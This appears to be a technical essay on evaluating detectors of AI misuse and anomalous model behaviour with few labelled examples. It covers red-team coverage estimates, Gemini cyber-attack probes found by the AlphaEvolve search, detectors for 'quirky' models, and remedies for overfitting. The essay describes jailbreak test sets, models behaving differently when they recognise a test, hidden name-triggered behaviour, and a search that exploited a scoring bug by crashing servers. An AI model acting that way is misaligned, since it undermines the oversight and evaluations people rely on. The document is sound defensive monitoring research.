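Intent is particularly hard to label. If an AI agent leaves a security hole in a program, reviewers who see only a record of its actions may be unable to tell whether it was sabotage or a mistake, because that depends on what the agent knew and was trying to do. Some cases are clear, such as when the agent has stated its purpose. But the evidence that would convince a reviewer would often also trigger a detector, so red-teamers who search for examples the detector misses tend to find ambiguous ones. Some of these may be mistakes that the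 detector was right not to flag.

Labels based on consequences are more reliable than labels based on intentions. There is a definite answer to whether an agent deleted a file without permission, even if nobody can establish why. The company can therefore test a detector of forbidden actions much more rigorously than a detector of bad intentions.

### How many families has nobody found?

The company can roughly estimate how much its red-teamers have missed by hiring two teams that work separately and comparing their findings. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose the first team finds 12 attack families, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 families. The teams found 16 different families between them, so they missed about 4.

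The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, or half. If it found half of all families, its 10 are half of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different families, so four would remain undiscovered.

The calculation assumes that the families on the first team's list were no easier for the second team to find than any others. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones. The same counts would be typical if there were 40 families, 10 easy and 30 hard:

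| | Number of families | Found by first team | Found by second team | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 8 | 7 | 10 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6 |
| Hard | 30 | 4 | 3 | 30 × (4/30) × (3/30) = 0.4 |
| All | 40 | 12 | 10 | 6.0 |

The estimate is still 20, half the true number. Nearly all the overlap comes from easy families, so the search looks more complete than it is. About 24 families remain undiscovered, almost all of them hard, while the estimate implies only four. Separate estimates for easy and hard families would fix this in principle, but the expected overlap among hard families is only 0.4. The two lists would usually have no hard families in common, and the formula would then divide by zero.

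Shared backgrounds and tools have the same effect, because they lead both teams to the same ideas. The estimate also leaves out any family that neither team could find, such as one that depends on a language nobody on either team speaks. If the teams divide the topics between them, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. Chance also affects the estimate, since an overlap of four would have given 30 families and an overlap of eight only 15.

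The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides attacks into families. If the teams are independent, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum. It doesn't show how much of the harm in actual use comes from undiscovered families, which could cause almost none of it or most of it.

### How red-team and artificial examples compare with real use

In *ToxicChat*, an early comparison with real use, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that users had sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, and labelled 7.1% of them toxic. At its standard setting, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of the toxic messages, and Perspective, a tool for scoring online comments, caught 2.7%.

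A classifier trained on six earlier toxicity datasets combined had a recall of 37% and a precision of 50%, while the same kind of classifier trained on ToxicChat had a recall of 69% and a precision of 76%. On jailbreaks alone, recall was 5% for the first and 84% for the second. Earlier research relied mainly on social media posts and machine-written text, so these results show that the source of the data matters, but they don't isolate the effect of red-teaming.

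ToxicChat also has a selection problem. To save work, Lin and colleagues discarded many messages that Perspective scored very low and treated them as harmless. In a trial, this would have lost only one of 48 toxic messages, but the exact 95% confidence interval for that share reaches 11%. The filter can only have made Perspective look better, because the toxic messages it removed were ones Perspective would have missed.

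Red-teamers set out to cause harm, but Le Jeune and colleagues attribute only 15% of the 68 incidents they collected to deliberate abuse and 76% to flaws in the model. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 12% of the harmful conversations, Perspective 10% and Microsoft's Azure tool 49%. GPT-4o, a general language model prompted with the researchers' own list of harms, flagged 90%. Part of the gap comes from the definition of harm, because more than a third of the incidents involved false information, which ordinary moderation tools can't check. The collection favours incidents that attracted publicity, and Le Jeune and colleagues say it shouldn't serve as a quantitative benchmark.

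Williams, Sheahan and colleagues provide more direct evidence about adversarial selection in an OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They wanted to predict whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. They took a uniform sample of real conversations with the previous model, had the new model write the next reply in each, and had another model grade the replies. For comparison, they used "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave.

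The uniform sample correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Challenging Prompts did so in 7, about what chance would produce. This is only suggestive, because there are so few cases. The two methods disagreed in at most seven cases, and even the most lopsided split consistent with the totals, 5 to 0, has a 6.3% probability of arising by chance. The study measured how often models misbehave, so it doesn't show whether using adversarial prompts would lead to a wrong ranking of detectors.

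Testing can change a model's outputs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that models may recognise hand-written, synthetic and adversarial prompts as tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the harmful outputs that red-teamers collect may differ from those that users see, even when the requests are similar.

Kaur compared the wording and meaning of prompts in two public red-team collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from ordinary use. The red-team prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Some of that difference must arise because most users aren't asking for anything harmful, so red-team prompts could differ from ordinary queries and still resemble real attacks. Outside researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks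 to check whether testing on red-team examples ranks detectors in the right order, and Kaur knows of none.

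## What happened when a search program designed misuse detectors for Gemini?

A developer without a large collection of real attacks can still test whether a detector chosen on some kinds of example also works on others. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with candidate detectors for Gemini, Google's family of language models, including some designed by a search program. Google drew on their findings for the probes it deployed in Gemini.

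### The task and the data

The detectors look for requests for help with cyber attacks. Each is a probe that reads the activations of one layer halfway through the model while Gemini processes a user's prompt. The probes don't classify Gemini's replies.

Many harmless prompts, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, resemble attacks. Kramár and colleagues call these prompts hard negatives and count them separately from ordinary traffic.

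They trained the probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 conversations that turn into an attack over several turns. They had many more examples for validation and testing:

| Kind of prompt | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | 8,283 | 33,132 |
| Ordinary, long | 202 | 812 |
| Short attacks | 483 | 918 |
| Long attacks | 429 | 1,718 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 80 | 320 |
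| Known jailbreaks | 4,277 | 17,108 |
| Attacks retold as stories | 103 | 431 |

The smallest validation set of attacks is eight times as large as the chatbot company's set of ten labels. The ordinary prompts come from real users, but experts or programs supplied the attacks. The long ordinary prompts average over 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them software code. The long attacks hide a harmful request before, after or within such code. The researchers made the known jailbreaks by applying published tricks, such as adding a suffix, to short attacks. They made the stories by having Gemini 2.5 Pro work each short attack into a narrative.

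Some of these counts overstate the evidence. The jailbreaks are variants of a much smaller number of prompts and tricks. To keep the test fair, the researchers excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because they shared their underlying request with the training data, which left 436. The test probably used 231 long attacks, since the miss rate on them is a multiple of 1/231 for all but one of the classifiers in the main results.

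The training, validation and test sets also differ on purpose. The ordinary short prompts for training come from one Google product, and those for validation and testing come from another. None of the validation prompts involve coding, but all of the test prompts do. A probe therefore does well on the test only if its threshold also works on a different kind of traffic.

### Nine error rates in one number

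Each probe has four false positive rates, two on ordinary prompts and two on hard negatives, and five miss rates, one for each kind of attack. Kramár and colleagues combine them into a weighted average,

weighted error = Σ *w*(*i*) · error(*i*) / Σ *w*(*i*),

with a weight of 5 for each miss rate, 2 for each false positive rate on hard negatives and 50 for each false positive rate on ordinary prompts. They set each probe's threshold to minimise this error on the validation data. The high weight on ordinary prompts reflects how rare attacks are.

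These weights don't reproduce the paper's test errors, but weights of 2, 2 and 50 do. So a miss seems to have counted one twenty-fifth as much as a false positive on ordinary prompts in the published results, rather than one tenth as much.

The weighted error also gives all five kinds of attack the same importance, however common each is in use.

### How the search worked

AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Here, each program defined a design for a probe:

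1. The researchers supplied a simple program for an attention probe, a known design.
2. The language model read some of the best programs so far and wrote a new one.
3. The system trained the new probe and scored it on validation data.
4. Programs with high scores became examples for later rounds.

A single large run tried about 2,500 designs.

The attention probe has a weakness that helps to explain what the search found. It computes a suspicion value *v*(*j*) for each token *j* and takes a weighted average,

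output = Σ e^*s*(*j*) · *v*(*j*) / Σ e^*s*(*j*),

where *s*(*j*) determines how much the token counts. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens, and each gets 50 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request makes up 85% of the average. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it makes up about 0.6%, so the probe can easily miss it.

The search had a different score from the weighted error, because the researchers ran it before they settled on their final metric. It was the largest of five terms, with lower being better:

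- 200 times the false positive rate on ordinary short prompts
- 40 times the false positive rate on long prompts
- 6.7 times the false positive rate on harmless security prompts
- 4 times the miss rate on short attacks
- 4 times the miss rate on long attacks

Only the largest term counts, so the search concentrates on whatever is currently worst. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks in the final tests, which would make the last term 3.5. None of the other terms would be much above 0.7, so a new design could hardly score better without catching more long attacks.

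AlphaEvolve soon found MultiMax, a solution the researchers had also found by hand. It takes the highest value from any token instead of an average, so surrounding code can't dilute a harmful request. However, a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. One of the researchers' own MultiMax probes missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. AlphaEvolve's final design goes through more complicated steps, then uses both the highest and the lowest values.

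Kramár and colleagues report that the search closed about half of the gap in test error between the attention probe and a perfect one. But they believe that a large early improvement came from "climbing randomness". A program could take the lead because its random seed happened to score well, which is another case of the winner's curse. The score made this easier by magnifying small differences. With 1,000 ordinary prompts, for example, one extra false positive would add 0.2 to the false-positive term, as much as missing another 5% of attacks would add to the missed-attack term. The researchers reduced the noise by training each program with several seeds.

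They also found that the gains on the test metrics were smaller than the search's own progress suggested. For the main results, they retrained the designs on the final training data. The weighted test error fell from 3.53% for the attention probe to 2.53% for the final design, a 28% reduction. The weights as printed would instead give errors of about 7.3% and 4.2%, a 42% reduction.

A search can also exploit a mistake in the scoring. The researchers had AlphaEvolve write jailbreak prompts to test the probes. The scoring program counted a missing response as a successful attack, so AlphaEvolve sometimes produced extremely long prompts that crashed the servers. The researchers then changed the scoring to count missing responses as failures.

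### What improved and what got worse

The average does not show the large changes in both directions. In the table, the early and final designs are AlphaEvolve's. Kramár and colleagues selected the hand-built probe for further experiments. It averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

| | Attention probe | Early design | Final design | Hand-built probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
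| **False positive rate** | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, long | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Hard negatives, short | 10.1% | 8.1% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| Hard negatives, multi-turn | 3.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 11.5% |
| **Miss rate** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 10.0% | 9.3% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 35.9% | 33.2% | 32.1% | 26.3% |
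| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| Attacks retold as stories | 43.4% | 28.1% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| **Weighted test error** | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% | 2.64% |

The miss rate on long attacks fell by 83 percentage points. That is far too much to be luck, because with 231 attacks the standard error of a miss rate is at most 3.3 points. But the improvement came with a false positive rate of 1.7% on ordinary long prompts, 17 times what the chatbot company would tolerate.

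Meanwhile, the miss rate on known jailbreaks rose from 2.4% to 11.3%, probably because the search scored designs on long attacks but not on jailbreaks. A design could therefore get worse at catching jailbreaks without lowering its score. The main text and an appendix differ on whether the score also covered ordinary long prompts, but neither lists jailbreaks as part of it.

This explains why the search didn't prevent the loss, but not what caused it. The appendix doesn't list the story attacks as part of the score either, yet their miss rate fell from 43% to 28%. Between the early and the final design, the miss rate on jailbreaks fell from 42% to 11%, even though the score didn't reward that. The final design flags fewer ordinary short prompts than the attention probe does, so a stricter threshold may also have contributed to the loss.

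A probe can catch long attacks without getting worse at catching jailbreaks. The hand-built probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and did as well on jailbreaks as the attention probe. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also helped. That probe missed 1.3% of the long attacks and 3.3% of the jailbreaks, and its weighted error of 2.38% was lower than the final design's, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

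The final design's advantage also depends on the weights. An earlier version of the weighted error counted misses a fifth as much, and the researchers changed it because it led to extremely high miss rates. Under the earlier weights, the attention probe had a weighted error of 0.94% and the final design 0.96%, so the search would have gained nothing. The final design missed 30% of the long attacks, compared with 92% for the attention probe, but it missed 47% of the jailbreaks, compared with less than 2%. Publishing both sets of results was good practice, because they show how much the ranking depends on a judgement about how much misses should count.

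The search used some long-context data that Kramár and colleagues otherwise kept for evaluation, so they considered whether this had contaminated their test. They think any effect was small, partly because the final design also did well with another language model, Gemma 2, on public tasks such as sorting news and judging ethical questions. Its median AUROC on those tasks was 0.983, the same as the attention probe's, so its advantage on the cyber data didn't carry over to them.

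### Choosing among 100 seeds

The researchers trained each design with 100 random seeds, kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on the validation data, and compared its test error with that of the median seed. Choosing the seed this way reduced the test error by 0.008 on average across the designs, but the median reduction was only 0.003. For one design, the chosen seed had a slightly higher test error than the median seed, at 0.086 against 0.084.

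The best seed on the test data was often much better than the one chosen by validation. For one design, the median seed had a test error of 0.038, the chosen seed 0.035 and the best seed 0.018. Averaged over the ten designs in the published results, the best seed's test error was 0.021 lower than the median seed's, so choosing by validation gave a little over a third of the possible improvement.

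The rest overstates the selection loss, because the best seed on the test data leads partly by luck on those items. But part of the gap may be a real loss, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might lead to better choices. Design mattered much more than the seed. The gap in test error between the best design and a simple linear probe was about 0.04, or about 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed.

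The researchers compared pairs of designs using a bootstrap, which imitates a repeat of the experiment by resampling its results. They repeatedly drew new sets of 100 from each design's 100 seeds, picked the seed with the lowest validation error in each set, and counted how often one design's pick had the lower test error. The final AlphaEvolve design beat the attention probe in more than 96% of comparisons. But the hand-built probe beat the final design in only 51%, and the result between the hand-built probe and a close variant was 48%, so the experiment didn't show which design was better in either pair.

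These percentages account for random variation between seeds, but not for variation from the choice of test prompts or from the search itself. The researchers report a single search run, and another run of 2,500 designs might have ended with a better or worse probe.

### Detectors for "quirky" models

None of these probes was best on every kind of attack. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that the ranking of detectors changed even more between tasks. They trained two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to behave differently depending on a name in the prompt. A model should answer as well as it can when the name is from one group, such as Alice, and follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it is from another, such as Bob. The detector has to identify when the model is using the rule of thumb.

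The main detectors learned only from easy questions with Alice-like names. The test used hard questions and names that the detectors hadn't seen. The two main kinds of input the researchers tried were the model's activations and attributions. Attributions estimate how much each of the model's attention heads affects its answer. Attention heads are small components that pass information between tokens.

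The table gives the AUROC on Mistral for one scoring method, the local outlier factor (LOF), which Wheat and colleagues also tested.

| Task | LOF on activations | LOF on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Population of cities | 0.987 | 0.909 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.658 | 0.432 |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.846 | 0.853 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.513 | 0.957 |

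Over the nine tasks with results for both detectors, activations and attributions have almost equal averages, 0.846 and 0.837. But a developer who compared them on the population task would pick activations, which are close to chance on the sentence task. Comparing them on the sentence task instead would lead the developer to pick attributions, which score only 0.08 lower than activations on the population task but do worse than chance on the sentiment task.

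The developer would have found the ranking harder to question after trying only detectors that use activations. Another scoring method, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an item lies from the average of the normal data. Across tasks and layers, its results on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with those of LOF on activations, but only 0.60 with those of LOF on attributions. Adding similar detectors to a search therefore gives little protection against a task on which they all fail.

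Results on one model didn't reliably carry over to the other either. On the population task, LOF on activations had an AUROC of 0.987 on Mistral but 0.581 on Llama, although both models had learned the unusual behaviour. Almost all correct answers in this task were "yes" for the easy questions and "no" for the hard ones, which complicates the comparison. The science questions had the same problem, and Johnston and colleagues didn't intend so extreme a shift.

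An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing the name, which made the results look better. EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, had reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on that version with a simple method. Johnston and colleagues found that detection became harder on most tasks when the names were more varied.

How a detector combines layers can matter more than which method it uses. In an update on the project, EleutherAI reported that the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.635 on the population task when it used one layer at a time, but 1.000 when it combined scores from different layers. On the sentence task, combining layers gave only 0.568. The single "best" layer in the update is the one with the highest average AUROC across all the tasks. Because this choice uses the test results, its figures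 may slightly overstate performance on a new task.

### What ten labels would have shown

Neither study varied the number of labelled anomalies used for selection, so neither measures how often ten labels lead to a poor choice. The probes for Gemini had much larger validation sets, and the main detectors for quirky models were trained without any labelled anomalies. But the published error rates are enough to estimate roughly which differences a developer with ten labels could have seen.

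If the ten were independent long attacks, the attention probe would catch about one and the final AlphaEvolve design nine or ten, so the developer would almost certainly see that the final design was better. If the ten were jailbreaks, and the two probes' misses were unrelated, the attention probe would correctly come out ahead in about 61% of samples, tie in 32%, and fall behind in 7%. With ten labels, a developer could therefore detect a dramatic change in how well a probe catches one kind of attack, but could easily overlook a fourfold increase in misses on another.

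Choosing between seeds would be harder still. With only ten validation examples of each of the five kinds of attack, sampling error in the miss rates alone would give the hand-built probe's weighted error a standard error of about 0.004. The median gain from choosing among 100 seeds was only 0.003, even with hundreds or thousands of examples of most kinds of attack. Seeds of the same design share some of this sampling error, which makes them easier to compare, but a developer with so few labels would probably gain little from choosing among them.

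The calculation covers only two finished designs. A search through 2,500 designs could pick a different one, and its choice would depend heavily on which ten attacks were labeled. If all ten were short, the attention probe and the final design would look about equally good, since they miss 10.0% and 9.7% of short attacks, and the developer would have no sign that one of them misses most long attacks.

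## How can a search be kept from overfitting a few labels?

The company has to use its ten labelled attacks both to choose a detector and to measure how good it is. Using all ten for both makes the measurement too high, while setting some aside for measuring leaves fewer for choosing. Most remedies reduce one of these problems by making the other worse.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation uses every label for both purposes, but never for both at once:

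1. Divide the labelled items into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part aside and run the whole search on the other four, using cross-validation within them to pick a winner.
3. Score that winner on the part set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other parts and average the five scores.
5. Run the search once more on all the labels and deploy its winner.

The whole search includes any choice that depends on the data. Sauer and colleagues point out that preparing the data often involves estimates, such as an average used to fill in missing values. If a probe subtracts the average activation, the company has to compute that average without the data it set aside.

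When two of the ten anomalies are set aside, a search over the 200 detectors that all have a recall of 0.6 has a 97% chance of finding one that catches all eight of the others. That detector catches 60% of the two held-out anomalies on average, so the final estimate is no longer optimistic. It is still noisy, with a standard error of about 0.15, because it rests on only ten anomalies. It also measures the search procedure, which may pick a different detector in each of the five outer folds, rather than the detector the company deploys. With five inner and five outer folds, 200 candidates require 5,000 training runs instead of 1,000.

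Nested cross-validation corrects the estimate of the chosen detector's performance but does little to help choose a better one. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared it with ordinary "flat" cross-validation, using 12 algorithms on 115 datasets. Flat cross-validation generally led to an algorithm of similar quality for practical purposes, as long as the algorithms had few settings to tune. A search through 1,000 probes and prompts doesn't clearly meet that condition.

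### Holding out whole families

If the company splits its labels at random, variants of the same attack will end up in both the training and test sets, and a detector can score well by recognising an idea it has already seen. Splitting by attack family or incident type avoids this. The company trains and tunes the detector on all families but one, scores it on the family left out, and repeats this for each family. Detectors that need no training, such as prompted judges, need the same split if anyone used the examples to adjust the prompt.

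*When Benchmarks Lie* measured the difference this makes by holding out whole datasets of malicious or harmless prompts. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets it hadn't seen. Across four language models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so the probe could have learned to recognize the source instead of the attack.

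Part of the drop may arise because the lower figure pools scores from many probes, each trained on different data, and their scales may not match. But accuracy on single datasets, which doesn't mix scores from different probes, also fell, by 1.2 to 25.4 points. Reweighting the training examples and several other standard fixes didn't close the gap.

Thresholds also need to be tested on held-out data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation called Gate AI that removes duplicates across datasets, fixes one threshold at a low false positive rate, and then tests whether that threshold still works on a held-out dataset.

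With a score for each family, the company can choose the detector with the best average or the one whose worst family is least bad. Suppose it has six families, and two detectors have these true recalls on each family when it is held out:

| | Each of five families | Sixth family | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector M | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Detector N | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

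M has the higher mean, but N has the higher score on its worst family. M is the better detector if the sixth family makes up less than about 21% of the harm in use. If its share is 5%, M catches 91.5% of the harm and N only 80%. Choosing by the worst family therefore protects against that family being common, but can let through much more harm if it is rare. It makes most sense when the company doesn't know the mix of families, or expects attackers to move to whatever family gets through.

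The worst score is also very noisy. Suppose each family has three examples. N's true recall is 0.80 in every family, so it catches all three examples in a given family with probability 0.8³, or 51%, and catches every example in all six families only 1.8% of the time. Its worst family usually scores one or two out of three, and its worst score averages 0.50. If M and N err independently, N has the better worst score in 63% of samples, the two tie in 28%, and M has the better one in 10%.

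That is tolerable when comparing two detectors that differ so much, but not in a large search. If 200 detectors are all as good as N, there is a 97% chance that at least one has a perfect score on every family. With 30 examples per family, N's average worst score would rise to about 0.71, but the company would need 180 examples.

### Changing the search

Schneider and colleagues sort the remedies for overtuning into changes to the score, the rule for picking a winner, and the search that proposes candidates. The easiest change is to propose fewer candidates and fix the list in advance.

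In the earlier example, one of 200 detectors has a recall of 0.8 and the rest have 0.6. With ten labels, a search through all 200 picks the best one about 7% of the time. A search through a shortlist of ten picks it 45% of the time if the shortlist includes it. The shortlist is therefore the better method if it has more than a 16% chance of including the best detector. A random shortlist has a 5% chance and would do worse than the full search, but the company's engineers need only modest knowledge of which methods tend to work to get above 16%.

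To avoid choosing a candidate because of a lucky seed, Google DeepMind trains each candidate with several seeds and averages the scores. This multiplies the training compute by the number of seeds, and it doesn't reduce the noise from the labels, because every seed uses the same ten anomalies.

Repeated cross-validation has a similar limit. It helps most when a single split would leave much of the data out of the validation set. A detector that needs no training can be scored on all ten anomalies, and repeating that gives the same answer. In the runs that Schneider and colleagues analysed, with 500 labelled items, optimism fell from about 3.0 percentage points with a single split to 1.0 with five-fold cross-validation and 0.2 with five repeats. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times requires 25 training runs per candidate.

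A search normally evaluates every candidate on the same split into training and validation data. In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) instead reshuffled the data, drawing a new random split for each candidate. With a fixed split, an unusual validation set can make a whole group of similar bad candidates score better than all the good ones. Reshuffling hedges against this because some good candidates will probably get a favourable split.

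The theory behind reshuffling predicts that it helps when the candidates differ little and the noise is not too similar across them. It should have almost no effect on cross-validation, which already uses every item for validation. In experiments, reshuffling clearly improved the choice of candidate when each had a single split, and made it nearly as good as with five-fold cross-validation, using far fewer training runs. With log loss on small samples, reshuffling usually made the choice worse.

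Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the same runs and found that, with a single split and AUROC as the metric, reshuffling led to the selection of a slightly better model (selection loss fell by 0.006) but made that model's score overstate its performance more (optimism rose by 0.055). None of this helps much with ten anomalies, because a split that holds out a fifth of the data would test each detector on only two of them. A detector with a recall of 0.6 would catch both 36% of the time.

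Early stopping ends the search before it can overfit the labels further. Makarova and colleagues (2022) proposed a rule for Bayesian optimisation that compares the improvement still expected with the noise in the cross-validation score. Schneider and colleagues found that the rule reduced relative overtuning by about a quarter in runs that had any. They suggest that it may stop the search before it finds candidates that really are better, and note that nobody has an unbiased way to estimate that noise.

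After a search ends, the company can also choose a simpler detector over the top scorer. The one-standard-error rule, popularized by a 1984 book on decision trees, picks the simplest candidate whose score is within one standard error of the best. If the best detector catches eight of ten anomalies, the standard error is 0.13, so a plain linear probe that catches seven would be chosen instead. Cawley and Talbot found that a simpler classifier often beat a more flexible one, which gives the rule some indirect support. However, the company sometimes gives up a real improvement by following the rule, and it has to define "simple" beforehand, or the definition becomes one more thing to tune.

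Andrew Ng's 1997 method, LOOCVCV, is also cautious. It estimates how many candidates one can compare before the winner's true error starts to rise, then picks a candidate at a matching percentile of the scores instead of the top one. Schneider and colleagues report that it worked on noisy artificial data but could be too conservative with little noise. The method assumes the candidates are independent draws, as in random search.

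Saving some labels for a final round between the leading candidates can make the chosen model worse. Lévesque (2018) found this when tuning support vector machines on 118 datasets, and Schneider and colleagues attribute it to having less data for tuning. Reserving five of ten anomalies would raise the standard error of each recall during the search from about 0.15 to 0.22, and the final round would be just as noisy. The winner's score in that round would also be optimistic, whereas its score on a separate test set of the same size would not be.

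### Shrinking the winner's score

Shrinkage combines a detector's score with what the company would have expected before testing it. If a detector catches *X* of *n* anomalies, and the prior expectation is a recall of *r*₀ that counts as much as *n*₀ observations, then

shrunk recall = (*X* + *n*₀*r*₀) / (*n* + *n*₀).

With a prior equivalent to 20 observations at a recall of 0.6, a detector that catches ten of ten events has an estimated recall of (10 + 12)/30, or about 73%. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from 56% to 87%, whereas the exact interval for ten of ten, calculated without a prior, starts at 69%.

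A prior worth 20 observations amounts to assuming that the candidates' true recalls have a standard deviation of about 0.11. Under that assumption, a third of the detector's lead over the average candidate is real. This fraction is *s*²/σ² in Hu and Tang's model. The company can estimate the spread by taking the variance of the candidates' scores and subtracting the variance expected from noise, or it can use the spread from earlier projects. A wrong prior gives a wrong answer; for example, if all 200 candidates had a true recall of 0.6, even 73% would be too high, and the correct prior would be infinitely strong.

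If all the candidates share one prior and are tested on the same ten anomalies, shrinkage makes their estimates less optimistic but leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the selection loss. The order can change when the company has reason to expect some candidates to do better than others. Suppose linear probes caught an average of 70% of anomalies in earlier projects and new judge prompts caught 50%, and each prior counts as much as 20 observations. A probe that catches nine of the ten anomalies then gets (9 + 14)/30, or 77%, and ranks above a prompt that catches all ten, which gets (10 + 10)/30, or 67%.

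Bayesian optimisation builds a model that predicts each candidate's score from its settings, and the company can choose by the predicted score instead of the measured one. A candidate that scored well when others with similar settings scored poorly then drops in the ranking, because its high score was probably luck. In Lévesque's experiments, this improved the final models beyond what reshuffling achieved.

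Shrinkage also makes two of the other remedies work better. The one-standard-error rule fails when the best detector catches everything, because the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero. With a shrunk recall of 73%, the standard error is 0.14, and a simpler detector that catches nine of ten qualifies. The company can also shrink each family's score towards the detector's average before looking for the worst family. If N catches one of three in its worst family and 80% overall, a prior worth six observations gives (1 + 4.8)/9, or 64%, a more sensible estimate than 33%.

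### Limiting what the search learns from held-out labels

All these remedies assume that the company controls the search. If engineers, or a language model that rewrites prompts, can keep submitting detectors and seeing their scores on a held-out set, they gradually fit the detectors to that set, and it no longer shows how the detectors perform on unseen data. Two algorithms from 2015 limit how much each score reveals about the set.

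Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout:

1. Compare the new detector's score on the training set with its score on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold *T* plus some random noise, report the training score.
3. Otherwise, report the held-out score plus random noise, and reduce a budget *B* by one.
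4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Thresholdout compares a detector's score on the training set with its score on a held-out set. As long as the detector doesn't overfit the training set, the developer learns only that the two scores are close. In a simulation with 10,000 held-out items and random labels, a classifier built by repeatedly consulting an ordinary held-out set appeared to be 63% accurate on that set, though its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout almost eliminated this overfitting. When some of the inputs did predict the label, the procedure still found a good classifier.

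The guarantee covers *m* detectors, each of which may depend on all the earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within *t* of the truth until *B* detectors have overfitted the training set. For a small budget, the required number of held-out items works out as

*n* ≥ 1,536 · *B* · ln(4*m*/β) / *t*².

The company is asking about recall, so *n* counts only anomalies. With 200 detectors, β = 0.05, a budget of one and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula requires about 1.5 million anomalies. Even a tolerance of 1, which every answer satisfies, would require about 15,000.

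Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their simulation used much less noise. But the method doesn't suit ten anomalies. A single anomaly moves recall by 0.1, so noise large enough to hide its contribution would be about as large as the differences the company wants to see. The simulation's threshold of 0.04 would also be far too strict. If a detector has a true recall of 0.6 and the same recall on the training set, its recall on ten held-out anomalies will differ from 0.6 by more than 0.04 in 75% of cases, so most detectors would use up budget without having overfitted.

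Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler algorithm for the public rankings in machine learning contests. It reports a new score only if that score beats the best so far by more than a fixed step η, and rounds it to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so a participant can't learn from small fluctuations. After *t* submissions, the probability that the reported best error differs from the true best error by more than ε + η is at most

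exp(−2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) · ln(4*t*/η) + 1).

If the error is the miss rate and 200 submissions are allowed, the company would need about 4,600 anomalies to be 95% sure that the reported figure is within 0.2 of the truth, even with the best choice of step. With ten anomalies, the bound on the probability is above 1 for every step and tolerance, so it gives no guarantee. With 50, it is still above 1 for any total error up to 0.9. If several engineers submit separately, the company needs more anomalies, in proportion to the number of accounts according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

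Blum and Hardt also give the standard bound for *k* candidates fixed in advance, 2*k* · exp(−2ε²*n*). With 200 candidates and the same error of 0.2, it requires only 112 anomalies. This is a strong reason to write down the list of candidates before anyone sees a score. With ten anomalies, however, even this bound allows errors of up to 0.67.

The Ladder is still useful as a rule of thumb. In a version without a fixed step, a new detector replaces the old one only if its lead exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. With ten anomalies, catching one more is not enough, but catching two more without losing any is. This rule would have blocked the toy search that climbed from six of ten to ten of ten, because each change gained only one anomaly. It would also block real improvements of that size, and it can't stop an unrelated detector from replacing the old one by catching four more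 through luck.

The evidence for the Ladder comes from much larger sets of labels. Blum and Hardt attacked a ranking based on 4,000 labels by submitting random guesses and combining the ones that scored well. The attack produced a large false improvement under ordinary scoring but only a small one under the Ladder. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had.

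### Averaging several detectors

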